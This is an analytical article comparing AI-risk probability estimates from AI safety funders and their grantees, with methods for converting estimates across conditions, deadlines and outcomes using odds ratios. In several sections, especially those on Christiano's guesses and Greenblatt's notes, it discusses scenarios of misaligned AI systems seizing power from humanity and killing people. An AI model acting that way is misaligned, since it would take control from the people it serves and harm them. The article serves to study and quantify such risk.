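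Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has the best-known p(doom) of the named recommenders. It was 70% in September 2025. He was one of three people on the Freedom Track in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that he also served on it the year before. SFF had expected the 2025 Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The track recommended $13.99 million, or 41% of the total, although nobody outside SFF knows how much of that was due to Mowshowitz.

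Two of the six people on the Main Track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the title leaves little doubt about what he expects if somebody builds superintelligence. MIRI was recommended $1.6 million in that round, but all except $46,000 came from the Freedom Track, so Soares and Bourgon presumably stood aside. They would still have had a say on other applicants, such as the AI Futures Project, which got three-quarters of its money from the Main Track.

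Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn in 2023, was also on the Main Track. In that interview, Tallinn said that before GPT-4 was trained, it would have been unreasonable to give it less than a 1% chance of destroying everything. Labenz replied that he couldn't really argue with that.

A grantee whose p(doom) is 70% could look extreme next to Open Philanthropy's contest judges, whose highest estimate was about 50%, but ordinary next to the people who recommended its SFF grant. The two funders do differ, but it's hard to say by how much. Three of the 2025 SFF recommenders are anonymous, and of the nine with names, only Mowshowitz appears in the widely copied lists of p(doom) estimates. People with alarming views are probably more inclined to announce a number, in which case the public estimates overstate the average.

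A similar caution applies to Andrew Critch, who gave 85% in November 2024. His biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website shows that he has some connection with the fund, but not that he was a recommender in any particular round.

### The Future Fund's 15%

The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the biggest new sources of money for AI safety for part of 2022. It published a more precise risk figure than any other large funder. That autumn its head, Nick Beckstead, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI.

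Beckstead put the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI at 15%, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070. By AGI he meant, roughly, a computer program that can do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. Anyone whose published analysis moved his estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win a $500,000 prize.

The numbers were his own subjective probabilities, and he warned in a footnote that they didn't necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the fund's donors. Elsewhere he described them as fair betting odds, with no detailed published model behind them. He found Joe Carlsmith's analysis helpful and its probabilities "pretty reasonable", though he thought the final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. His 15% is about twice the roughly 8% that Carlsmith's original figures imply, assuming advanced AI is developed.

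The two thresholds may be more useful to a modern reader than the 15% estimate. Beckstead described them as positions that would significantly alter the fund's thinking about AI, so by his account an estimate of 10% or 25% would have changed its plans little. A grantee who said 30% gave twice his estimate, but the difference wouldn't have mattered much to either of them. A grantee at 80% was well above the upper threshold. Other funders rarely say how far off their estimates would have to be before they changed their plans.

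Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it had been a mistake, and he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. Some readers suspected that the fund was biased toward underestimating the risk instead. One commenter thought that "prestigious mega-philanthropy" was inherently conservative and that a gloomy outlook didn't fit in. Another found 15% much too low and worried that entrants, who didn't know exactly why the fund believed what it did, might attack arguments it had never relied on. If nobody won, the fund could then take that as strong evidence that it was right.

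The contest never got that far, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's team resigned. In an update written in a personal capacity, Beckstead said the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraged entrants to submit their work to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest the following year. That contest asked nearly the same question about risk, so his 15% is directly comparable to its judges' range and falls in the lower half of it.

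### Were grantmakers less worried than everyone else?

While the Future Fund's prize was still open, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether Beckstead's number was typical of big funders. The first said that most of the movement's leading grantmakers had roughly the same views as Beckstead, who had previously run grantmaking on long-term risks at Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought the largest funders believed that doom wouldn't happen by default and still needed persuading that the risk given AGI was well above 35%.

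The second commenter doubted that these grantmakers tended to have estimates as low as those in Carlsmith's report, and guessed that staff at the Future Fund were a lot more sceptical of AI risk than those at Open Philanthropy. In a survey he had run the year before, four Open Philanthropy staff gave their probability that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems weren't doing what the people deploying them intended. Their answers were 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%.

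The first commenter called the numbers interesting and said it was great news if Open Philanthropy already believed this. The sample was only four people, as the second commenter acknowledged, and they chose to answer. The question also differed from Beckstead's, since it didn't assume AGI by 2070, and the future can be drastically worse than it might have been even if nobody loses control of AI. But the spread from 6% to 50% is close to the contest judges' range, which suggests that Beckstead's number was a poor guide to what the more worried half of Open Philanthropy's staff believed.

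### Individual donors and smaller funds

Other donors' estimates are mostly remarks from interviews. All the figures below come from the donors themselves, but they are based on different definitions of catastrophe and cover different time periods.

| Person | Connection with AI safety funding | Estimate | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | Gave the Future of Life Institute a very large sum in cryptocurrency in 2021 | 12% | August 2025 |
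| Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | Leads the institute, which also makes grants | Above 90% | April 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Gave the same institute $10 million in 2015 | About 10% to 20% | Various remarks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Prospective large donor | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic co-founder | Prospective large donor | 0% to 10% | July 2025 |
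| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic safety researcher | Managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund | Over 10% for human extinction within a decade | September 2026 |

Buterin's 12% comes from an interview with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who thinks the danger is much greater. It's the clearest number from any individual donor who has given a comparable amount. But it reveals little about the views of the people who spend the money, because Tegmark heads the institute that received the gift. Buterin's and Tegmark's figures give opposite answers about whether one of the institute's grantees sounds more alarmed than its funder. Tegmark's is the better choice in most cases, since Buterin gave the money years ago and doesn't select the grantees.

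Musk is a weaker benchmark because his gift dates from 2015 and he has since started his own AI company.

Anthropic's founders and staff are in the table mainly because of what they may give in future. Amodei, Mann and Hubinger disagree with one another, so there won't be a single "Anthropic donor" figure to compare grantees with. Mann's highest estimate is lower than Hubinger's lowest, even though Hubinger was estimating only the risk of extinction in the next ten years. All three also work for a company that sells AI.

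Hubinger has experience as a grantmaker. In mid-2021 he wrote the grant report of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, with Asya Bergal, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Luisa Rodriguez. None of these four is in the usual p(doom) lists. *July 2021* also reports that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. A researcher with a grant from the fund in those years may therefore have received some of Tallinn's money without applying to SFF. Two separate groups of evaluators would each have made a decision about that money.

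An estimate from Habryka could count as a grantee's or a funder's, depending on the year and the grant. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025, and in 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, which according to Manifund uses the same S-Process as SFF.

The closest available estimates for the OpenAI Foundation come from people at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said only that his p(doom) was "big enough to take seriously" in October 2025. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who is now on its board, gave a probability of about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that AI takes over. He gave these estimates well before he joined the board, and he may have no say in individual grants.

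### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

The most important missing estimates are those of Moskovitz and Tuna, who pay for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Neither appears in the widely copied lists of p(doom) estimates, and no estimate from either is commonly used as a benchmark. They may still have given a figure, since the people who compile such lists can easily miss a remark on social media or in a long interview.

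Grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are weak evidence of a donor's risk estimate, because SFF's process is built for delegating decisions to recommenders. For its 2026 round, SFF lists $480,000 from Moskovitz and $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It also lists $3,011,000 from Moskovitz for Lightcone Infrastructure, several times what Tallinn gave. A donor who thought the danger was negligible would be unlikely to fund PauseAI, but readers can infer very little else from the grants.

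## Putting the estimates on one scale

Nick Beckstead's 15%, unlike Joe Carlsmith's 5%, is conditional on someone developing AGI by 2070, so some of the gap would exist even if Beckstead and Carlsmith agreed about everything. Most pairs of published estimates have a similar problem, which comes from one or more of four sources.

| What differs | Common versions | Effect on the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
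| The event | Extinction, AI takeover, permanent loss of humanity's potential | Extinction gives the lowest figure |
| The time limit | Within ten years, by 2070, ever | A later deadline gives a higher figure |
| The condition | "If AGI arrives by 2070", "if nobody takes precautions", or none | Most of the usual conditions raise the figure |
| The weight on other people's views | Inside view, or all-things-considered view | Among people worried about AI, the inside view is usually higher |

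Arithmetic can put estimates with different conditions on one scale, and often estimates of different events too. It helps much less when the time limits differ, and hardly at all when people give different weight to others' views.

### How one person can be at both 20% and 50%

Paul Christiano published his guesses for several versions of the question in April 2023, after seeing people misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. "Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

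| Outcome | Guess | Made up of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% for AI that humans build, 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI which that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths, and 15% for things like a permanent dystopia |

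A journalist can accurately report Christiano's estimate as 50%, by rounding the last row, or as 20%, by rounding either of the others. The widely copied lists use the 50%, which would make a grantee who gives 40% for AI takeover look less worried than Christiano. But Christiano's own estimate for takeover is 22%, so the grantee is clearly more worried.

Christiano gave a second 50% figure in the discussion below his guesses. He said that if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, the chance of human-built AI taking over would be about 50%, compared with the 15% in the table.

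*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, all things considered. Christiano's 2023 estimate was also 15% but had no deadline, so recording both as "15%" would miss a large increase in his worry.

Christiano's numbers don't give a ten-year estimate to compare with other people's. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% after three years, less than his 15%, so he must expect the risk to rise, to about 6% a year in the second and third years. If it stayed there, the ten-year total would be about 44%. But he may think that most of the danger comes in a short period when companies first build superintelligence, in which case the total could be much closer to 15%. Without more information from him, his three-year figure only sets a minimum for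 the ten-year risk.

### Removing a condition

The rule for conditions comes from basic probability. Write D for the catastrophe and C for the condition:

P(D) = P(D given C) × P(C) + P(D given not C) × P(not C)

That is, the unconditional probability equals the conditional probability times the probability of the condition, plus any risk that remains without it.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would become able to build the kind of AI he describes. If we assume they can, his estimate rises from 5.1% to about 8% (5.1% ÷ 0.65). The second half of the formula is zero because his scenario can't happen unless they can. Beckstead's 15% is then about twice Carlsmith's estimate, down from about three times before the adjustment.

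Even a twofold gap may overstate their disagreement. Beckstead's estimate assumed that somebody actually develops AGI, while Carlsmith's 65% was only the chance that building it would be possible and affordable. If we also grant Carlsmith's second premise, that there are strong incentives to build such systems, his figure becomes 9.9%. By the time Beckstead published his estimate in autumn 2022, Carlsmith had also raised his own to over 10%. Dividing that by the same 65% gives over 15%, so the two may hardly have disagreed by then. A higher chance of feasibility would lower the result, though never below 10%.

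The second half of the rule, adding the risk from cases where the condition fails, is easy to forget. Suppose a grantee puts the risk at 30% if AGI arrives by 2070, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it will. Those cases contribute 24 percentage points to her total. If her funder's estimate has no deadline, she also has to count the other 20% of cases, in which AGI comes later and could still be dangerous. If she thinks the risk in those cases is 20%, they add 4 points, and her comparable estimate is 28%.

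Converting a conditional estimate to an overall one is useless when the condition is very unlikely. Christiano thinks people will make at least some effort to prevent a takeover, so his 50% for a world without any effort contributes almost nothing to his overall 15%, and you can't work out either figure from the other. The 50% indicates how hard he thinks the problem is by default.

The same difficulty comes up with organisations that say superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. If a speaker puts that risk at 95% and thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody builds it, her unconditional estimate is at least 67%. If she expects a treaty to prevent it and gives only a 30% chance, her estimate could be as low as 29%. One person who replied to Christiano put the risk above 95% if governance fails, and hesitated to give a firm number for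 the chance that governance succeeds. That's a reasonable position, but it can't be compared with a funder's unconditional figure. Neither can Ajeya Cotra's "more likely than not".

### From takeover to extinction

The rule also converts an estimate for one event into an estimate for another when the second happens only through the first. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI control laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds. When asked in a 2026 forum discussion for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years, he put AI takeover in that period at "like 35%" and said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow.

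In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people alive on average. Multiplying a 35% chance of takeover by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction. This is a little rough, since "mostly agree" leaves room for Shlegeris to differ and the calculation omits extinction without a takeover.

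Greenblatt's definitions affect what the 9% covers:

- A takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, and don't get it through deals with humans that they largely honour.
- Death includes changing people without their informed consent until they are extremely different, or in ways they would consider about as bad as dying.
- Extinction means that every human is dead because of the takeover, within 300 years of it.

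The 9% is the probability that AI takes over in the next ten years and humanity dies out within the three centuries after that. Shlegeris's probability of extinction within those ten years must be lower.

The 25% is much more contested than the multiplication makes it look. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes". He gets most of the 25% from a scenario in which AI systems expand industry so fast that they make the Earth uninhabitable, and smaller amounts from AI that kills people to secure its power or because it wants to. He expects many takeovers to spare humanity because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, so even a tiny motive to do so could be enough. A commenter on the post thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AI would care even that much. Someone who therefore put the chance of extinction after a takeover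 at 85% would turn the same 35% into 30%, so the multiplier has to be one that the person whose estimate is being converted accepts.

Converted this way, Shlegeris's estimate of extinction risk is about level with those of two of the donors, although the headline figure is around three times as high as either of theirs. Vitalik Buterin's p(doom) was 12%, and by a listener's account he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more in the same interview. Evan Hubinger gave over 10% for extinction within a decade. Shlegeris may be the least worried of the three, because Shlegeris's estimate covers 300 years.

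When a speaker gives no multiplier, we can still put the events in order. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's figure for extinction is a minimum for their figure for existential catastrophe. *AI Reference Classes*, a prize-winning essay by Freitas-Groff (2023), finds AI control of the world far more likely than extinction, with existential risk in between. *Catastrophe* alone can mean something much less severe. In *p(doom)*, Marcus uses it for an incident that kills perhaps 1% of the population, which he considers a lot more likely than extinction. A grantee who gives 20% for such an incident could be less worried than a funder who gives 10% for extinction.

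*Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* describes civilisations that give up most of their potential while everyone in them flourishes. Such a future can count as an existential catastrophe, but it seems odd to call the people in it doomed. Someone who counts these futures will give a higher estimate than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same things to happen.

### Inside views

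There is no rule for turning an inside view into an all-things-considered one, and one person's two estimates can differ widely. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% as his all-things-considered estimate and over 50% as his independent impression. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines its author's probabilities for eleven claims about AI into an inside view of 37.5%. He felt this was far too high and, after discounting it for various biases, arrived at 3.38%.

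Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives 70%, and she gives equal weight to colleagues whose typical estimate is 10%. Averaging the two on the odds scale, which the next part explains, gives her about 34%. With less deference she might be at 55%. Almost nobody publishes the weights they use, so an outsider can't calculate the inside view from the all-things-considered figure, or the reverse. It is safest to compare inside views with inside views and to mark a comparison as doubtful when one side hasn't said which kind it gave. All-things-considered figures also have some agreement built in if a grantee counts her funder among the people she defers to.

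### Measuring the gap that remains

Even when two figures are estimates of the same thing, subtracting one from the other is a poor way to compare them near 0% and 100%. A move from 45% to 49% is a slight change of mind, but a move from 95% to 99%, also four points, cuts the chance of survival from one in twenty to one in a hundred.

Odds work better for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1−p), so 15% is odds of about 0.18 and 95% is odds of 19. The *odds ratio* of two estimates is the odds of one divided by the odds of the other. For 95% and 15%, it is about 108.

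| From | To | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 49% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 8% | 15% | 7 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 50% | 35 | 5.7 |
| 15% | 95% | 80 | 108 |

Dividing the probabilities doesn't work either, because the answer depends on whether you count doom or survival. From 15% to 95%, doom becomes 6.3 times as likely and survival 17 times less likely. The odds ratio is the product of the two, about 108, and is the same size whichever way you count. It is also the strength of evidence needed to justify the change, so someone at 15% would need evidence 108 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one to move to 95%.

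No agreed threshold separates a meaningful odds ratio from noise, but published estimates from people in this field suggest one. Christiano wrote that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new, which is an odds ratio of about 4. He recommended treating his percentages as having half a significant figure. Beckstead's prize thresholds of 7% and 35% were odds ratios of 2.3 and 3.1 from his 15%, so a shift that would have changed the Future Fund's plans was smaller than Christiano's day-to-day variation. The judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest, at 5% and 50%, differed by an odds ratio of 19. As a rule of thumb, an odds ratio under 4 between a grantee and a funder can't be distinguished from agreement. Between 4 and about 20, they differ by no more than colleagues at one funder did. Anything well above 20 is a real disagreement, provided both were answering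 the same question.

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who worked on estimating these risks, suggested a different test in a comment on Marcus's essay. You first decide how high or low a probability would have to be to change your decision. If you'd act the same way at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls inside that range, you have no reason to refine the number. By that standard, a funder and a grantee whose estimates differ by an odds ratio of 50 could still want the same projects.

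A person may give a range to show their own uncertainty or, like the contest's organisers, the spread of answers in a group. Lists of p(doom) wrongly present 10–90% as Holden Karnofsky's own estimate. With a group's range, it's better to compare an estimate with both ends. The odds for a grantee at 80% are 4 times those of the highest contest judge and 76 times those of the lowest, and we can't be more precise without knowing where most of the judges were.

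If a speaker's own range has to become a single number, that number should be the square root of the product of the odds at the two ends, converted back to a probability. For 5% to 50% this gives 19%, compared with an ordinary midpoint of 27.5%. The method fails if one end is zero, as in Benjamin Mann's 0–10%, because the result is then 0%, which is infinitely far from any nonzero estimate on a log-odds scale. It is more sensible to record his estimate as "under 10%".

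A one-sided estimate gives a one-sided odds ratio. "Over 95%" against 15% is an odds ratio of at least about 108, and it may be far higher because odds rise steeply between 95% and 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and the odds at that figure are more than 500 times the odds at 95%. Two lower bounds can't strictly be compared, since a grantee at "over 80%" and Carlsmith at "over 10%" could in principle have the same estimate. In practice, someone whose estimate is 80% doesn't say "over 10%", so it's reasonable to use the stated threshold as a rough estimate and note that it's only a minimum.

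### Is p(doom) too vague to compare?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think nobody should exchange these figures at all. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists several things the term could mean, including AI killing everyone within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years, or soon after AGI or superintelligence arrives. He points out that people argue about these for different reasons. One dispute may be about whether today's kind of AI can reach AGI, and another about how hard superintelligence is to align.

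A commenter on King's post imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. By *doom*, Alice means that humanity loses power, while Bob means that everyone dies. Bob thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose power, so they agree that this will probably happen but disagree about whether it is acceptable in exchange for AI. Neither the agreement nor the disagreement is clear from their p(doom) figures.

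Conversion answers this objection when the speakers have defined their terms, as Christiano and Greenblatt did. It doesn't work for an undefined number like Jaan Tallinn's "80% doomed or something". A fair comparison would leave such a figure out or show how the result changes under each plausible meaning. King doesn't object to probabilities as such, but he recommends that people who understand them say exactly which events they mean. Conversion requires the same information.

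The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces Yudkowsky's own list of complaints. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do. The rule for conditions allows this as long as the speaker gives the separate figures, for example one for building superintelligence soon with present techniques and another for everything considered. He also objects that most people have no training in putting numbers on their beliefs. Hinton presumably agrees, since he told CNN that "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

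Converting a rough guess to another scale doesn't make it more accurate, so it helps to ignore small gaps and focus on large ones, which survive a lot of error. Liron Shapira, who asks his podcast guests for their p(doom), says that more than a third of them give answers outside 10–90%. Max Tegmark's was over 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball's was under 0.1%, an odds ratio of at least about 9,000. Noise can't plausibly account for that gap, and Shapira thinks it explains most of their disagreement over policy. *In partial defence of p(doom)* similarly argues that the number isn't much use between people who know the arguments well, but that the public can learn from honest answers how worried people in the field are.

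Yudkowsky's other objections are harder to get around. People with the same number can have very different pictures of the problem. One may think that alignment is nearly hopeless but that governments will step in, while another thinks it is fairly easy but that companies will be careless. Both could estimate the risk at 20%, so a grantee and a funder with these views would appear to agree. Yudkowsky suggests asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, which would separate these two people. Commenters found that question confusing too, because it is unclear whose policy is meant and how low the risk has to be to count as prevention.

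He also says the number works socially like an astrological sign, and King reports that some people use a high p(doom) as an ingroup signal. If that's right, a grantee's 80% may partly reflect her social circle, and even a careful conversion won't remove that influence.

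## Matching grantees' public claims to the funders who pay them

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on research, training and advocacy. The widely copied lists give his p(doom) as over 80%, dated December 2023. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 for CAIS, enough for about one more year of operations. Comparing his figure with the views of Coefficient Giving's staff in 2026 therefore matches him with a funder that had planned to stop funding CAIS by late 2024.

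A fixed procedure prevents most mistakes of this kind:

1. Choose organisations from a funder's list of grants, before looking up what anyone there has said about risk. A search that starts from famous pessimists will find pessimists.
2. Record each funder, the date and size of its grants, and roughly what share of the organisation's money they supplied.
3. Find the public claim closest in time to the grant. Note whether the organisation made it or a leader was speaking personally, and keep any condition or deadline attached to it.
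4. Convert the claim where possible, and compare it with the same funder's published figures from about the same time.

A claim is *inside* if it falls between the funder's lowest and highest figures. It is *near* if it falls outside that range but differs from the closest figure by an odds ratio of less than 4. That is about how much Paul Christiano says his answers vary from day to day. Claims further out are *far above* or *far below*. The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest gave figures as high as 50%, so a grantee's estimate must be at least 80% to count as far above theirs.

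Few funders have published enough to make a range. Open Philanthropy's range is the judges' 5% to 50%, which also has to cover Coefficient's grants in 2025 and 2026 because there is no newer one. Jaan Tallinn's range runs from 35% (his 7% per tenfold increase in computing power, over six increases) to the 80% he gave for a world where he stops working on the problem. Both ends of his range are shaky. Vitalik Buterin has given a single figure, 12%.

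### Leaders with famous numbers

CAIS received most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records $4,025,729 in April 2023. With the exit grant, the total is about $11.1 million. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from tax filings, attributes $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in recorded grants for 2023 and 2024 to Good Ventures, or about 70%. This figure leaves out the exit grant, and such filings don't show gifts from individuals, so the true share could be somewhat different.

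Hendrycks's "over 80%" implies odds at least 4 times those of the most worried judge, just enough to count as far above the range. Putting the estimates on the same basis would widen the gap slightly, because the judges assumed AGI by 2070 and he apparently didn't. Two years earlier, his estimate was reportedly about 20%, which was well inside the range and predated Open Philanthropy's first grant to CAIS. So his estimate left the range either shortly before the funding began or during it.

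The figure is his own. CAIS's best-known public position is its one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, so people with estimates of 2% and 90% could both sign it.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $289,000 of Tallinn's money for CAIS and $772,000 for its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund. Hendrycks's risk estimate is close to the top of Tallinn's range.

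The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a longer history with both funders. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in November 2021, lists $14.76 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.41 million from Buterin and $1.09 million from Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's share is a little under half of the roughly $33 million in gifts on the page. By its own account, Open Philanthropy first gave $500,000 in 2016, "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda, then renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. It said its largest grant, $7,703,750 in 2020, followed the combined judgments of a committee.

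The lists put Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, at over 95%, which is at least 19 times the odds given by the most worried judge. They don't date his figure, though, and he might have given a different one in 2020. The comparison with Open Philanthropy is mostly of historical interest, since its last grant listed on MIRI's page is more than six years old.

Tallinn is the better match today, though MIRI could not count on all of the $1.6 million that SFF recommended for it in 2025. MIRI had already received $215,000 as an advance, and the other $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. Yudkowsky's odds are at least 4.75 times those implied by Tallinn's 80% estimate. That is still far above Tallinn's, but a slightly different remark from Tallinn on a podcast would have erased the gap.

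MIRI's position is unusual in being nearly identical to its leaders'. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) summarises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as arguing that the present path will "almost certainly" end the human species. That claim is conditional, and under nearly the same condition, the inside view of Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser is that everyone would probably die or lose all power. On that question, the gap between his "probably" and MIRI's "almost certainly" is much smaller than the gap between 5% and 95%.

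The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is hard to treat as a grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* records $100,000 in March 2016, Longterm Wiki reproduces an entry for $176,000 in November 2020, and EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total at $1.9 million. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 alone, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities. FLI's *Finances* describes Buterin as "our largest donor by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. FLI raised little money in 2025 and covered the difference from reserves that work as an endowment, partly funded by his 2021 gift.

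In April 2025, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, gave a figure above 90%. The odds ratio between that and Buterin's 12% is at least 66, the largest in this comparison. But Buterin gave the money unconditionally, so Tegmark has no renewal to worry about. Tegmark's figure is near the 80% given by Tallinn, who has sat on FLI's board since it began and has donated in the past. FLI's policy positions come from its staff and board, so the estimate is Tegmark's own, not FLI's.

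The AI Futures Project falls within its funder's range of risk estimates. In 2025, SFF recommended $2 million of Tallinn's money for the project, about a quarter of it as a matching pledge. The project's founder, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a risk estimate of 70–80% in April 2025, the month the project published *AI 2027*. In July 2026 he appeared on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, in an episode whose title included a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong".

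*Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) examines an interview transcript and finds that Kokotajlo's 70% referred to a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. Many people took it to mean a 70% chance of extinction, but Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview to make clear that extinction was only one possible outcome of such a catastrophe. If he accepted Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, his 70% would imply about an 18% chance of extinction, though he may think the fraction is higher.

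The project doesn't commit to the 70% estimate in its documents. *AI 2027* is a forecast with two endings, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he doesn't expect this delay to happen, so his estimate doesn't describe the risk under his own plan.

### Large grantees with quieter leaders

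Redwood Research is one of the best test cases, because Coefficient currently funds it and its chief executive has given a numerical risk estimate. Smith reports a $36 million grant in November 2025. Before that, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Alexander Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy, so Coefficient probably supplies most of Redwood's budget.

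Buck Shlegeris's estimate of a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years is inside the judges' range. The judges' estimates had no ten-year limit, so his comparable figure is somewhat higher, but it would have to more than double to count as far above theirs. He gave this estimate in reply to a question on a forum, and Redwood has no official number.

Epoch AI relies on Coefficient even more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, about $48 million of it from Coefficient or Open Philanthropy. The latest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of the three-year, $68 million grant that Coefficient's grantmakers recommended, so it is presumably the first instalment. Epoch also has contract income from companies and governments.

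Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and says its staff are split. It doesn't recommend policies. None of this is a risk estimate that could be placed inside or outside a range. Treating neutrality as a low estimate would be wrong, because a person can be neutral about AI progress while putting the risk at 2% or at 30%.

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, is a different case because its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, is plainly alarmed but does not put a number on the risk in the statement considered here. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces that statement, in which she writes that developers are likely on track to build AI capable of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, possibly within a few years, and that experts are not on top of the situation. Someone could agree with all of this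 while putting the chance that such AI will cause either outcome at 5% or 60%.

A careless search would still turn up a number for Barnes, who mentioned "like 1% chance of takeover risk" in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She was arguing that even a risk that small would be too much to impose on the world to get AI's benefits sooner. Listing the 1% in a table as METR's p(doom) would make Barnes, one of the field's more worried leaders, appear to be among the least worried.

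METR also has too many funders for a simple match. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million through a fundraising initiative that pools many donors. SFF recommended $548,000 in 2025, all but $120,000 of it as a matching pledge. METR names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and SFF among its funders but not Coefficient, though its list ends with "many others". Tallinn's risk estimates are a poor benchmark for METR because he has given such a small share of its funding.

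Two more large grantees have nobody on the usual p(doom) lists. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, and SFF recommended another $756,000 in 2025.

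### An institute that publishes other people's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published risk estimates much lower than its funder's, but they come from participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, not from FRI itself. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other fields. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams where superforecasters and specialists debated their reasons and could revise their forecasts.

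The median superforecaster's final forecast was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist's was 3%. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. FRI reports these as the participants' forecasts, so calling 0.38% "FRI's p(doom)" would misattribute it.

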